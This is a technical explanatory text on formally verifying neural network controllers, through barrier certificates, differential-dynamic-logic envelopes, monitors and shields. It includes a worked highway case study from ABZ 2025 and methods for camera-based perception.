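The third condition concerns the rate of change at each instant, so it suits a controller that reads the state continuously. When time advances in steps, we compare one step with the next. If B is at or below a fixed limit now, it must still be at or below that limit after the step. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) state in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* that, for systems of this kind, a certificate exists whenever the system is safe. The hard part is finding one simple enough to check. B could be 0 for every state the loop can reach and 1 for all others, but we would have to know the reachable states to write it down.

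### Proposing, checking and retraining

Most tools use two programs to search for a certificate. A *learner* proposes a function that meets the conditions at a sample of states, and a *verifier* looks for any state where the conditions fail. If the verifier finds one, the learner uses it to propose a new function. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes this pairing of an imprecise learner with an exact verifier as unintuitive, but reports that it works on many problems. The learner's mistakes slow the search without making the result unsound, because only the verifier can accept a certificate.

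Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, applied the loop to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a straight path. The car starts within 1 unit of the path and 11 degrees of its direction. It must never be more than 5 units away or almost at right angles to the path. Their procedure has four steps:

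1. Simulate runs from random starting states.
2. Find a quadratic function that is positive and falls along all of these runs.
3. Ask a solver whether the function fails to fall at any state between the initial set and the unsafe states. If it does, simulate a run from that state and go back to step 2.
4. Choose a level ℓ so that the region where the function is below ℓ contains the initial set and no unsafe states. The certificate is the function minus ℓ.

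Tuncali and colleagues tested controllers with 10 to 1,000 neurons, 30 times each. The loop needed one to three candidates on average, and average total times ranged from 32 seconds to 12 minutes. Controller size wasn't the main difficulty, since the controller with 300 neurons took the longest, while the one with 1,000 took two and a half minutes. But the system has only two state variables, so a quadratic function has few coefficients and the solver has a small space to search.

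Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, worked on a similar steering problem but trained the controller and certificate together, as two small neural networks, instead of keeping the controller fixed. The training procedure penalised any sampled state that broke one of the three conditions. The first pair of networks failed the formal check. They then required B to fall at a rate of at least 0.01 near the boundary, instead of just falling, and retrained. This margin helps the condition hold at states between the sampled ones, and the second pair passed. The verified controller kept the car within its limits but drove it far to one side of the path, so they had to add terms to the training penalty to improve the steering.

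Checking a certificate is often the slowest part. According to Li and colleagues, the general-purpose solvers that many such studies use scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors. Each condition on a certificate is an inequality that must hold over a region, so α,β-CROWN can check it the same way it checks a property of a network.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into training. The method computes bounds on the certificate B over the entire initial set and the entire unsafe set. It also splits the state space into pieces, discards those where B cannot be zero, and bounds dB/dt on the rest. The training penalty is zero only if all these bounds satisfy the certificate's conditions, so a zero penalty proves that the certificate is valid.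 The neural network here is the certificate, so to verify a learned controller this way, the tool would also have to bound the controller's output as part of the equations of motion.

Alavi and colleagues handle much larger systems, but only *monotone* ones, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Road traffic is an example, since more cars now never means fewer cars later. If the unsafe states are those with too many cars, the busiest corner of a box of traffic states leads to the worst outcome, so one simulation from that corner covers the whole box. With this shortcut, they certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659.

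A car that brakes as it nears an obstacle isn't monotone, because a position further forward leads to a lower speed. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can form part of a larger monotone one, but the larger system has more state variables.

### A rule for every safe controller

A barrier certificate for a closed loop proves safety only for the controller in that loop. A *control envelope* is a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state, and a single proof covers every controller that obeys it.

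Suppose a car is at distance d from a stopped obstacle and travelling at speed v. Its brakes can always slow it by at least B. The controller chooses an acceleration A, which is negative for braking, and may not get to choose again for T seconds. By then the car has covered vT + AT²/2 and is travelling at v + AT. If it brakes fully from that point, it needs another (v + AT)²/(2B) to stop. The choice is therefore safe if

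d > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

Expanding the square and collecting terms gives

d > v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).

The first term is the distance the car needs if it brakes fully now. The second is the extra distance it uses up by doing something else for T seconds, and it vanishes when A = −B. At 20 m/s, with a decision every second, the rule requires these distances:

| Action | Dry road (B = 5 m/s²) | Wet road (B = 4 m/s²) |
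|---|---|---|
| Brake fully | 40 m | 50 m |
| Hold speed | 60 m | 70 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 69.4 m | 81.5 m |

The braking car from the first section holds its speed only if it reads more than 62 m, so it obeys the envelope on the dry road. On the wet road, it violates the envelope whenever it reads between 62 and 70 m, the same readings that led to crashes.

The invariant behind the rule is d > v²/(2B), which means the car still has room to stop. By the calculation above, any permitted action preserves the invariant until the next decision. Full braking is always permitted while the invariant holds, so the controller always has a safe choice. Decisions can come at irregular intervals, as long as they are never more than T seconds apart.

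The formula needs a separate case for a car that would stop before the T seconds are over. At 2 m/s, with B = 5 and T = 1 as before, a car braking at 3 m/s² travels 0.67 m before stopping, but the formula requires only 0.6 m because it treats the car as rolling backwards after it stops. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* uses the true stopping distance in this case. If the obstacle is a car that may brake, its own stopping distance adds to the available room, and the rule becomes the RSS safe-distance formula.

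### Differential dynamic logic

To prove an envelope formally, we need a language that can express both decisions and motion. *Differential dynamic logic* (dL) describes a system as a program whose steps may include differential equations. If α is such a program, the formula [α]P means that P is true after every possible run of α. Written partly in words, the claim about the braking car is

d > v²/(2B) → [(choose any A that the rule permits; drive for up to T seconds)*] d > 0.

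The star means "repeat any number of times", so the claim has no time limit. "Choose any" leaves the decision open, so the proof covers any controller that obeys the rule, including a neural network. To prove the claim, an engineer supplies the invariant and shows that one pass through the loop preserves it. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each step. Quantities such as braking deceleration can remain symbols throughout, so an engineer who learns that the brakes give only 4 m/s² can change the number in the rule without redoing the proof.

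### VerSAILLE: from the envelope to the network

A proved envelope tells us nothing yet about a particular network, which might ignore the rule. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, connect the two with a method called VerSAILLE:

1. Prove an envelope in dL, or take one from the literature, together with its invariant.
2. Use a procedure called ModelPlex to turn the envelope into an arithmetic formula that relates the controller's readings to its output.
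3. Ask a network verifier whether any state in the invariant makes the network give an output that breaks the formula.
4. If there is none, the closed loop with this network is safe for unlimited time.

For the braking car, the verifier has to show that the network's output A satisfies the envelope rule whenever d > v²/(2B). The proof in dL has already dealt with the car's motion over time, so this is a property of the network alone, like the ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues checked. Unlike those, a property that comes from an envelope guarantees that the closed loop is safe.

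But the rule contains squares and products, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight lines and divide the inputs into non-overlapping regions. They pass the resulting linear questions to an existing verifier. If it reports a counterexample, they find the surrounding region in which the network reduces to a single linear formula and check the original condition there exactly, which removes false alarms. For one aircraft network, the division produced about 19,000 questions, whereas a simple expansion of the formula could have produced 39 trillion.

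Teuber and colleagues trained cruise-control networks to follow a car that drives at constant speed. The larger network, with four layers of 64 nodes, chose an unsafe action for about 3% of inputs, some of which led to crashes in simulation. They retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. They then proved the retrained network safe everywhere except at distances below 0.08, where it would need a backup that brakes. The proof took 124 seconds.

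They also gave a small part of the problem, 0.009% of the states, to four tools that prove safety only for a limited period. One took almost 12 minutes to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, and the other three returned "unknown". The comparison puts these tools at a disadvantage because the benchmark allows accelerations of up to 100 in either direction, about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres and seconds.

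For the VerticalCAS aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope from an earlier safety proof for ACAS X. They assumed that the intruder flies level, and covered height differences of up to 8,000 ft and climb or descent rates of up to 100 ft/s. They left out the advice "clear of conflict" and checked the network for each previous piece of advice separately.

| Previous advice | Verdict | Time | Regions with unsafe advice |
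|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

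In one counterexample, the system advises the pilot to climb and then reverses to a descent, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. Even with a level intruder, the two networks found safe don't make the whole system safe, because it switches to another network as soon as its advice changes. Teuber and colleagues also found counterexamples for those two networks when the intruder is climbing or descending.

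A counterexample of this kind consists of a state and a forbidden action, but the closed loop may never reach that state. Before calling a controller falsified, an engineer has to find a run that reaches that state from the initial set. The proofs are also limited, because a network is usually reliable only within the range of inputs it saw in training. Teuber and colleagues check only that range, so the guarantee no longer holds if a run leaves it.

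Even so, the check can reveal faults that testing misses. Teuber and colleagues trained another network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash. Verification showed that it could choose unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Only particular sequences of gusts caused problems, and the simulator's random wind almost never produced them.

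### Monitors and shields

The ModelPlex formula is plain arithmetic, so a computer in the vehicle can evaluate it before each action. The network then needs no proof.

A *monitor with a fallback* checks the network's chosen action and, if it breaks the rule, replaces it with a fixed safe one, such as full braking. Many networks rank several actions, so a *shield* can remove those that break the rule and take the highest-ranked action that remains.

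Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s on the dry road, 65 m from the obstacle, and the network ranks accelerating first, holding speed second and braking third. Accelerating requires 69.4 m, so neither the monitor nor the shield allows it. The monitor brakes fully, while the shield holds the car's speed, which requires only 60 m. At 55 m from the obstacle, both would brake.

Frequent interventions make for a poor ride, so Mitsch suggests using the rule during training to reduce them. Each action's safety margin is the available distance minus the required distance. In the example, the margin for accelerating is −4.4 m. If the training reward includes this margin, the network can learn that an action is dangerous without crashing first.

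Both components rely on the numbers in the rule. On the wet road, a monitor that still uses B = 5 would let the car hold its speed 62.1 m from the obstacle, and the car would crash. ModelPlex can produce a second monitor, which checks whether the vehicle moves as the model predicts. It would detect that the car was slowing by only 4 m/s each second, but not until the car began braking 42.1 m from the obstacle, when it would need 50 m to stop.

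Engineers can also build shields without dL, for example by using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to calculate a safe invariant set numerically. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which makes it impractical for large systems. Most shields also assume that the system's behaviour is known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need this assumption. Its method uses samples to estimate ranges for the probabilities of what happens next, then permits only actions that are safe enough in the worst case within those ranges. The guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty, and the shield becomes less restrictive as samples accumulate.

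### Choosing between the three

| | Barrier certificate | Envelope plus network proof | Monitor or shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | a model of the closed loop, including the network | a proved envelope, its invariant and the network's weights | a proved envelope, live readings and a safe action to fall back on |
| Main cost | finding the function and checking it | minutes to hours of computation per network | a quick check before each action, and interventions that may hurt performance |
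| After retraining | check again, and perhaps search again | repeat only the network proof | nothing to repeat |
| Leaves open | whether the loop is safe, if the search fails | whether the loop ever reaches a state where the network breaks the rule | whether the network is safe without the monitor or shield |

An envelope is the natural choice when somebody has already worked out what counts as safe, as with braking distances and aircraft separation. Less familiar systems may not have one. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) studies a small drone whose flight is more complex than what KeYmaera X and similar tools usually handle. The drone's specification has no time limit, and the available tools couldn't express it, so the paper had to split it into two simpler tasks, one that ignored the drone's overall motion and one with a time limit. A certificate search needs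 less insight from the engineer, but it may end without an answer.

Of the three approaches, only a monitor or shield works when a supplier won't reveal the network's weights. But it needs an action that is always safe, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air the way a car can stop on a road.

None of the three shows that a vehicle will reach its goal. For example, a car that brakes fully at every decision obeys the envelope. Mitsch explains that to prove a controller also reaches its goal, an engineer needs either a finite plan that gets there or a function that measures progress towards it.

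## A worked case: the highway controller that passed its tests

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* applies an envelope proof, a network check, a monitor and a shield to the same simulated car. Enguerrand Prebet, Samuel Teuber and André Platzer did the study for the 2025 ABZ conference, a formal methods meeting that set participants a shared problem. They find that the car's highway controller is unsafe and investigate why it never learned to brake in time.

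The organisers supplied a written specification, a driving simulator called highway-env and several trained networks. Their repository, *ABZ 2025 Case Study*, also contains scripts for training new networks.

### The proof for two cars in one lane

The team first proved an envelope for two cars in a single lane. The other car may choose any acceleration within its limits at any moment, and the controlled car's braking strength may vary between a minimum and a maximum. When the controlled car is behind, the rule is the braking envelope with the front car's stopping distance added.

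The proof also covers a controlled car that is in front. In the worst case, the car behind accelerates as hard as it can to the top speed V, so the controlled car has to accelerate away from it. Let v be the controlled car's speed and a the acceleration it can rely on, and let w be the other car's speed and A its greatest acceleration. Leaving out the length of a car, the gap must exceed

(V − v)²/(2a) − (V − w)²/(2A).

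Suppose the top speed is 40 m/s, the controlled car is travelling at 20 m/s, the car behind at 30 m/s, and both can accelerate at 5 m/s². The controlled car then needs a gap of 40 − 10 = 30 m. Under RSS, the rear driver would be responsible for a crash, but here the controlled car has to prevent it.

KeYmaera X checked each of the two proofs in less than 20 seconds. The rest of the study deals only with a controlled car that follows another car.

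### No crashes in 1,000 runs, then 14,917 dangerous regions

The first network had two layers of 256 nodes. It received the positions and speeds of the car it controlled and up to four others, and scored three actions: brake, hold speed and accelerate. The car took the action with the highest score.

The car never crashed in 1,000 simulated runs in highway-env's default traffic. By the 3/n rule, its crash rate in that traffic was probably below 0.3%.

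The team then checked the network against the envelope for two cars, using Teuber and colleagues' method. The verifier looked for states in which braking would still prevent any crash but the network chooses an action that the envelope forbids. It found 14,917 regions of such states in 3.6 hours. One region would have been enough to show that the network violates the envelope, but the team had the tool list them all.

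A forbidden action doesn't always lead to a crash, because the envelope allows for a front car that brakes at full force and for weak brakes on the controlled car. The team therefore took representative states from the regions and simulated what happened next. They found 538 crashes in default traffic and 3,593 when the front car braked hard. If they ran one simulation per region, 4% of the regions led to a crash in default traffic and 24% did under hard braking.

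The specification permits a run to start in any state from which braking would prevent a crash. These runs all started in such states, so they show that the controller does not meet its specification.

The team also worked out that the car would have avoided every one of the 538 default-traffic crashes if it had braked instead. This is good evidence about the individual crashes, because the start and the traffic were the same and only the car's action differed. It doesn't explain why the network chose the wrong action.

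### Adding a monitor or a shield

A separate test used 1,000 randomly drawn starting states from which braking would prevent a crash. In each run, the front car made an emergency stop while the controlled car's brakes were at their weakest. The network crashed in 996 of the 1,000 runs. With a monitor or a shield, it never crashed.

| | Default traffic: reward | Default traffic: crashes | Front car brakes hard: reward | Front car brakes hard: crashes |
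|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 17.63 | 0% | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| With monitor | 16.72 | 0% | 16.47 | 0% |
| With shield | 17.63 | 0% | 16.47 | 0% |

The reward favours high speed and penalises collisions. In default traffic, the shield didn't lower the reward, while the monitor lowered it slightly, probably because braking is its only response. The car held its speed in 6.3% of time steps with the shield and in none with the monitor.

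Prebet and colleagues had to loosen the shield before it would work in the simulator. The shield was originally designed to act only while the vehicle moves as the model predicts, but the simulated car departed from the model so often that the shield would have been off in most states. They changed the shield to check only whether braking would still work from the car's current state. They also had to widen the speed limits in that check, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

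### Why the network never learned to brake in time

Prebet and colleagues give three reasons, all to do with the simulator in which the network was trained:

- The other cars rarely brake hard. They follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic researchers developed to study congestion.
- The controlled car always gets its strongest brakes, although the specification allows weaker ones.
- Runs seem to start from only a small part of the permitted states.

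A calculation shows how much the first two could matter. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the controller makes one decision a second. If the front car never brakes hard in training, the controlled car can follow 10 m behind it without crashing. If both cars can brake at 5 m/s², the controlled car needs the 30 m gap from the RSS example. If it can brake at only 4 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 5 m/s², it needs 52.5 m. If training never includes the second or third situation, nothing in it teaches the network to keep such a distance.

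The verifier supplied the evidence for the third reason by finding starting states that led to crashes even in default traffic, where 1,000 ordinary runs had produced none. This means that the simulator rarely or never starts ordinary runs from such states.

### A second network, trained in harder traffic

The team trained another network to see whether they could do better. The table compares the two.

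| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking by other cars in training | rare | 15% chance of starting in each control round |
| Starting states in training | simulator's default | at least 80% chosen so that braking would prevent a crash |
| Network size | two layers of 256 nodes | two layers of 16 nodes |
| Brakes assumed in the specification | a range of strengths | always 5 m/s² |
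| Training steps | 20,000 | up to 40,000 (best version after 22,000) |
| Crashes in 1,000 runs with hard braking ahead | 996 | 0 |
| Cars covered by the verification | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Dangerous regions found | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from those regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from those regions, hard braking ahead | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second network passed the test that the first had failed, and the reward in that test rose from 5.44 to 16.08. But verification, which took 1.9 hours, still found thousands of regions where the network chose a forbidden action.

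The counts in the last two rows show only that both networks violate the specification. We can't conclude from them that the second network is worse than the first. The simulations started from states that the verifier had picked because the network makes a mistake there, so the counts don't give crash rates. The second verification also covered more cars, and one region can be far larger than another.

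The second network had no crashes in 1,000 random runs but 8,713 in runs from the verifier's list. These results are consistent because a random start may seldom land in a dangerous region. The team also had to thin out the traffic to draw enough starting states from which braking would work, so the cars probably started further apart than usual.

Even a successful proof would not have covered a common danger on real roads, a queue in which the cars at the front slow down first. This is because, for runs with more than two cars, the team assumed that each car was faster than the one behind it.

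### Crashes caused by the simulator's time steps

The team again checked whether an emergency stop would have prevented the crashes. In 181 of the second network's crashes in default traffic, and 40 of its crashes with hard braking ahead, the car would still have crashed. According to the proof, this is impossible, because braking is always safe in the states from which these runs started.

The cause was the way the simulator calculates motion. Like CLIPPER and FABRIC, it moves the car in jumps (the *Euler method*). It treats the speed as constant during each step, so a braking car travels slightly too far. For a car that starts at speed v and brakes to a standstill, the extra distance is

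v × (length of a step)/2.

A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. Simulated at ten steps a second, it needs 41 m, and at 100 steps a second it needs 40.1 m. If the car starts braking 40.5 m from a stopped obstacle, it crashes in the coarse simulation and stops in time in the fine one.

Prebet and colleagues found that the false crashes disappeared when they increased the number of steps from 10 to 100 a second. In almost all cases, the crash that the network had caused remained. Without the proof, the team could easily have blamed these crashes on bad luck, since a crash despite full braking looks unavoidable.

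### A "brake" action that could speed the car up

Another mismatch was found before any of these tests. In the written specification, "brake" always slows the car unless it is already stationary. In the configuration used for the supplied networks, each action instead changes a *target speed*, which can be any multiple of 5 from 0 to 40 m/s. A simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards that target.

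Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and its target speed is 20 m/s. The "brake" action lowers the target to 15 m/s, so the car speeds up. Similarly, "faster" can slow the car down if the raised target is still below the current speed.

The safety proof therefore didn't apply to the supplied networks. The team switched to a configuration in which the actions set the acceleration directly, and trained their own networks with it. That configuration takes a lowest and a highest acceleration. If an engineer enters a list of three actions, such as −5, 0 and 5, the software uses only the first two numbers, −5 and 0, as its limits, so the car can never accelerate.

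The study found six differences between the specification and the simulator:

| | Written specification | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| "Brake" and "faster" | slow the car down and speed it up | change a target speed, which can have the opposite effect |
| Front car | may brake at full force at any time | rarely brakes hard |
| Controlled car's brakes | may be weaker than their maximum | always at their maximum |
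| Starting states | any from which braking prevents a crash | apparently a small part of these |
| Motion | continuous | in steps |
| Speeds | between zero and a maximum | sometimes outside this range |

The team treated the specification as correct and changed the simulator's settings to match it. They acknowledge that the error can instead be in the model, in which case they would have needed a different model and a new proof.

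### How far the retraining supports the explanation

The three reasons for the first network's failure are plausible, but the second network's results don't confirm them. The team changed the traffic, the starting states, the network size, the assumed brakes and the training length all at once. They also changed the test: the first network was tested with the weakest brakes and the second with the full 5 m/s². Any of these changes could account for part of the drop from 996 crashes to none.

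The first network's own results have a similar problem. It had no crashes in default traffic and 996 when traffic ahead braked hard, but the second test also weakened the car's brakes. We can't tell how many of the 996 crashes would have happened with full brakes.

To separate the causes, the team could retrain the first network with one change at a time and give every version the same test. Training involves chance, so they would need several networks for each setting. Training five networks for each of the five changes, plus five with no change, would take 30 runs.

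The second network's results also suggest that rare emergency braking isn't the whole explanation. If a car has a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control round, it will begin one within ten rounds about 80% of the time. Hard braking must have been common in training, yet the network still made dangerous choices in thousands of regions. It may have had too few close starts, too few nodes or too little training.

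The team concluded that highway-env in its present form is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. That conclusion doesn't depend on which cause mattered most, because a simulator that leaves out situations the specification requires a controller to handle can't show that the controller handles them.

### Other solutions to the same problem

The conference proceedings, *Rigorous State-Based Methods* (2025), contain four other solutions. One models RSS in a process algebra, a formal language for systems that run side by side. Another, *On The Road Again (Safely)*, uses the tool Stark to analyse how well a car's behaviour withstands disturbances. It relies on statistical model checking, which uses many simulated runs to estimate how likely a property is to hold, so it does not prove that the property holds in every run.

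*Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* (Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that needs no envelope. The shield checks the network's ranked actions against a model of the traffic and accepts the first one that is safe until the next cycle. An action is safe if the *time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed, never falls below two seconds. This limit follows a Japanese safety standard and United Nations guidelines on collision warnings. The paper reports that the shield prevented collisions with only a small loss of efficiency.

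However, two seconds isn't always enough. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 m/s, 200 m from a stationary one, and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 160 m to stop. After two more seconds at that speed, the gap is 120 m. The time to collision is still three seconds, so the car hasn't broken the rule, but it can no longer stop in time. The envelope would have required it to brake earlier. Other cars rarely stop suddenly in highway-env's default traffic, so tests there would seldom reveal the problem.

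In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues kept the supplied networks and added an enforcer, a component that commands the car to slow down when the gap is below the RSS distance. In simulations lasting up to 100 seconds each, the car crashed 210 times in 400 runs without the enforcer and once in 800 runs with it.

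Those figures somewhat overstate the enforcer's benefit, because 200 of the 210 crashes came from networks that the organisers had deliberately trained to crash. The ordinary networks crashed in 10 of 100 runs on a three-lane road and in none of 100 runs on a single lane.

The most cautious version of the enforcer also made the car almost useless. With an ordinary network on a single lane, the car covered about 80 m in 100 seconds, compared with 970 m without the enforcer. Once the car had fallen too far back to detect any vehicle ahead, the enforcer switched off and the network slowed the car to a halt. A version that also made the car speed up when the road was clear covered 1.44 km, but it overrode 40% of the network's decisions.

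Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to prove that the enforcer issues a command to slow down whenever the gap is too small. This does not prove that the car avoids a collision. With the supplied networks' settings, a command to slow down could in principle speed the car up, so the evidence that the enforcer prevents crashes comes from the simulations.

The one crash with the enforcer happened on the three-lane road, with a network trained to crash and one decision a second. The enforcer received the positions of only the four nearest cars ahead. These didn't include the car ahead in the controlled car's lane until the controlled car had overtaken another vehicle, and by then it was too late to stop. With two decisions a second, the team saw no crashes in 100 runs. There would still be a 13% chance of that result if the crash rate had stayed at one in 50, and the team accepts that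 rare failures may remain.

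## Controllers that see through cameras and act under chance

The highway controller received the positions and speeds of other cars as numbers. Many vehicles have to estimate these numbers from camera images. Nobody has a formula for the images that a street can produce, so a verification tool has no set of inputs to check. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) argue that there is no point in trying to prove anything about how a street turns into an image, because we can't fully list the conditions that matter, such as lighting and road surface, or say how they affect the pixels.

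Allowing every possible image doesn't help, because the set would include a picture of an empty road "taken" 10 m from an obstacle, and no controller would pass. Researchers therefore replace the camera with something that a tool can analyse. Some also replace the network that interprets the images.

### A generative model in place of the camera

TaxiNet is an experimental network from Boeing that guides aircraft on the ground. It estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line (p) and how far its heading is off (θ). A rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

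In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz (not Guy Katz, who led the Reluplex work), Corso and colleagues (2021) verified a small version that takes grey images of 8 × 16 pixels. They trained a *generator*, a network that produces an image from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's position and heading. The other two have no fixed meaning and account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. During training, a second network learned to distinguish generated images from 10,000 flight-simulator images, while the generator learned to produce images that the second network would misclassify as simulator images.

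Joining the generator to TaxiNet gives a network with four inputs instead of 128, and an engineer can state a range for each of the four. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Divide the positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, bound the steering angle over every image that the generator can produce there.
3. Calculate which cells the aircraft could reach next.
4. Work backwards from the edges of the runway to find the cells from which the aircraft might leave it.

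At 5 m/s, the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position if its heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge pointing outwards. In a forward analysis of headings within 10 degrees of straight, the reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

These guarantees hold only for images that the generator can produce. To see how much the generator misses, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the closest generated one. One rejected generator seemed to produce only views between two dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would not have covered any image with a dash. The generator they chose matched the training images much more closely, but those images all came from 200 m of one simulated runway, so the proof doesn't cover rain, dusk or another airport.

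### Emergency braking from images

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), Cai, Fan and Bak applied the idea to a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. The car starts up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. They divided these starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells but left 38% undecided.

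In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) decided all of them by splitting the problem in more ways and adding a backward analysis from the unsafe states. They also attempted a colour version, using a different stand-in for the camera. Its extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. It has 29,000 parameters, against 3.9 million for the earlier colour generator, and it reproduced unseen images better, scoring 0.82 rather than 0.49 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1.

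| Images | Method | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The tool had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided colour cells.

No controller could have stopped the car in time from most of the falsified cells, so those cells don't show a flaw in this controller. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², so it needs 900/(2 × 7.93) = 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. Even with full braking from the first moment, the car could not stop in time from about 32% of the starts in the range, and the tool falsified about 35% of the cells.

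For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original perception network with a smaller one of 98,000 parameters. The original has 1.73 million parameters and an average distance error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the smaller network, but it is much harder to verify. In about ten GPU-hours, the tool verified 120 cells with the small network and only 10 with the original, which is the largest perception network in the study. The task is far simpler than driving, since the car only has to brake for one obstacle in a simulator. There is also no proof connecting the stand-in to a real camera.

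*End-to-end* controllers turn images directly into commands without first estimating a distance. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) analyses such controllers for simulated braking and three small control tasks. Its method predicts a single image for each state, which makes the calculation easier but leaves out changes in lighting and weather.

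### Rendering a reconstructed scene

An engineer can build a 3D model of a real place and calculate what a camera would see there, instead of training a network to imitate the camera. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) do this with *Gaussian splats*, which represent a scene as many coloured, partly transparent blobs learned from photographs. Their tool calculates the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over a range of camera positions, such as a sideways shift of up to 10 cm.

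The hardest part is handling the order of the blobs from front to back. Suppose a red, a green and a blue blob overlap, and any of them could be in front. If the tool lets all three be in front at once, their colours add up to white, which no real image would show. Li and colleagues avoid this by checking, for each pair of blobs, which one hides the other, instead of sorting them all by distance. The tool handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs.

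The resulting bounds define a sound set of inputs for a perception network, provided that the 3D model is accurate. However, a model built from photographs taken on a dry afternoon doesn't cover the same street in snow. Li and colleagues bound the images but don't verify a controller. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) verifies controllers in closed loop by bounding how pixels change as objects in the scene move, but only for simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

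### Replacing perception with its error rates

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) removed the images from the analysis altogether. They ran the full-sized TaxiNet, which takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, on 11,108 labelled images and counted its mistakes. The table shows the results for heading.

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
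|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Adding a similar table for position turns the closed loop into a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading from the tables, applies the controller's rule and moves the aircraft. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the centre line. For 30 steps, the calculation takes less than a tenth of a second.

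We can work out the chance of failure in the first two steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The controller turns it right if TaxiNet reads "centred, heading left", which has probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. Other misreadings raise the chance of a right turn to 0.266. After that turn, the aircraft is right of centre and heading right, and a second mistaken right turn, with probability 0.037, would take it past 35 degrees. The chance of failing this way within two steps is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. That is high, probably in part because the model has only three headings, so a slight misreading can lead to a full turn.

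The result also depends on how well the images represent real taxiing. The 0% in the table means TaxiNet never read "left" as "right" in 2,101 images. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but they left out mistakes they had never observed, and the calculation became too slow beyond four steps.

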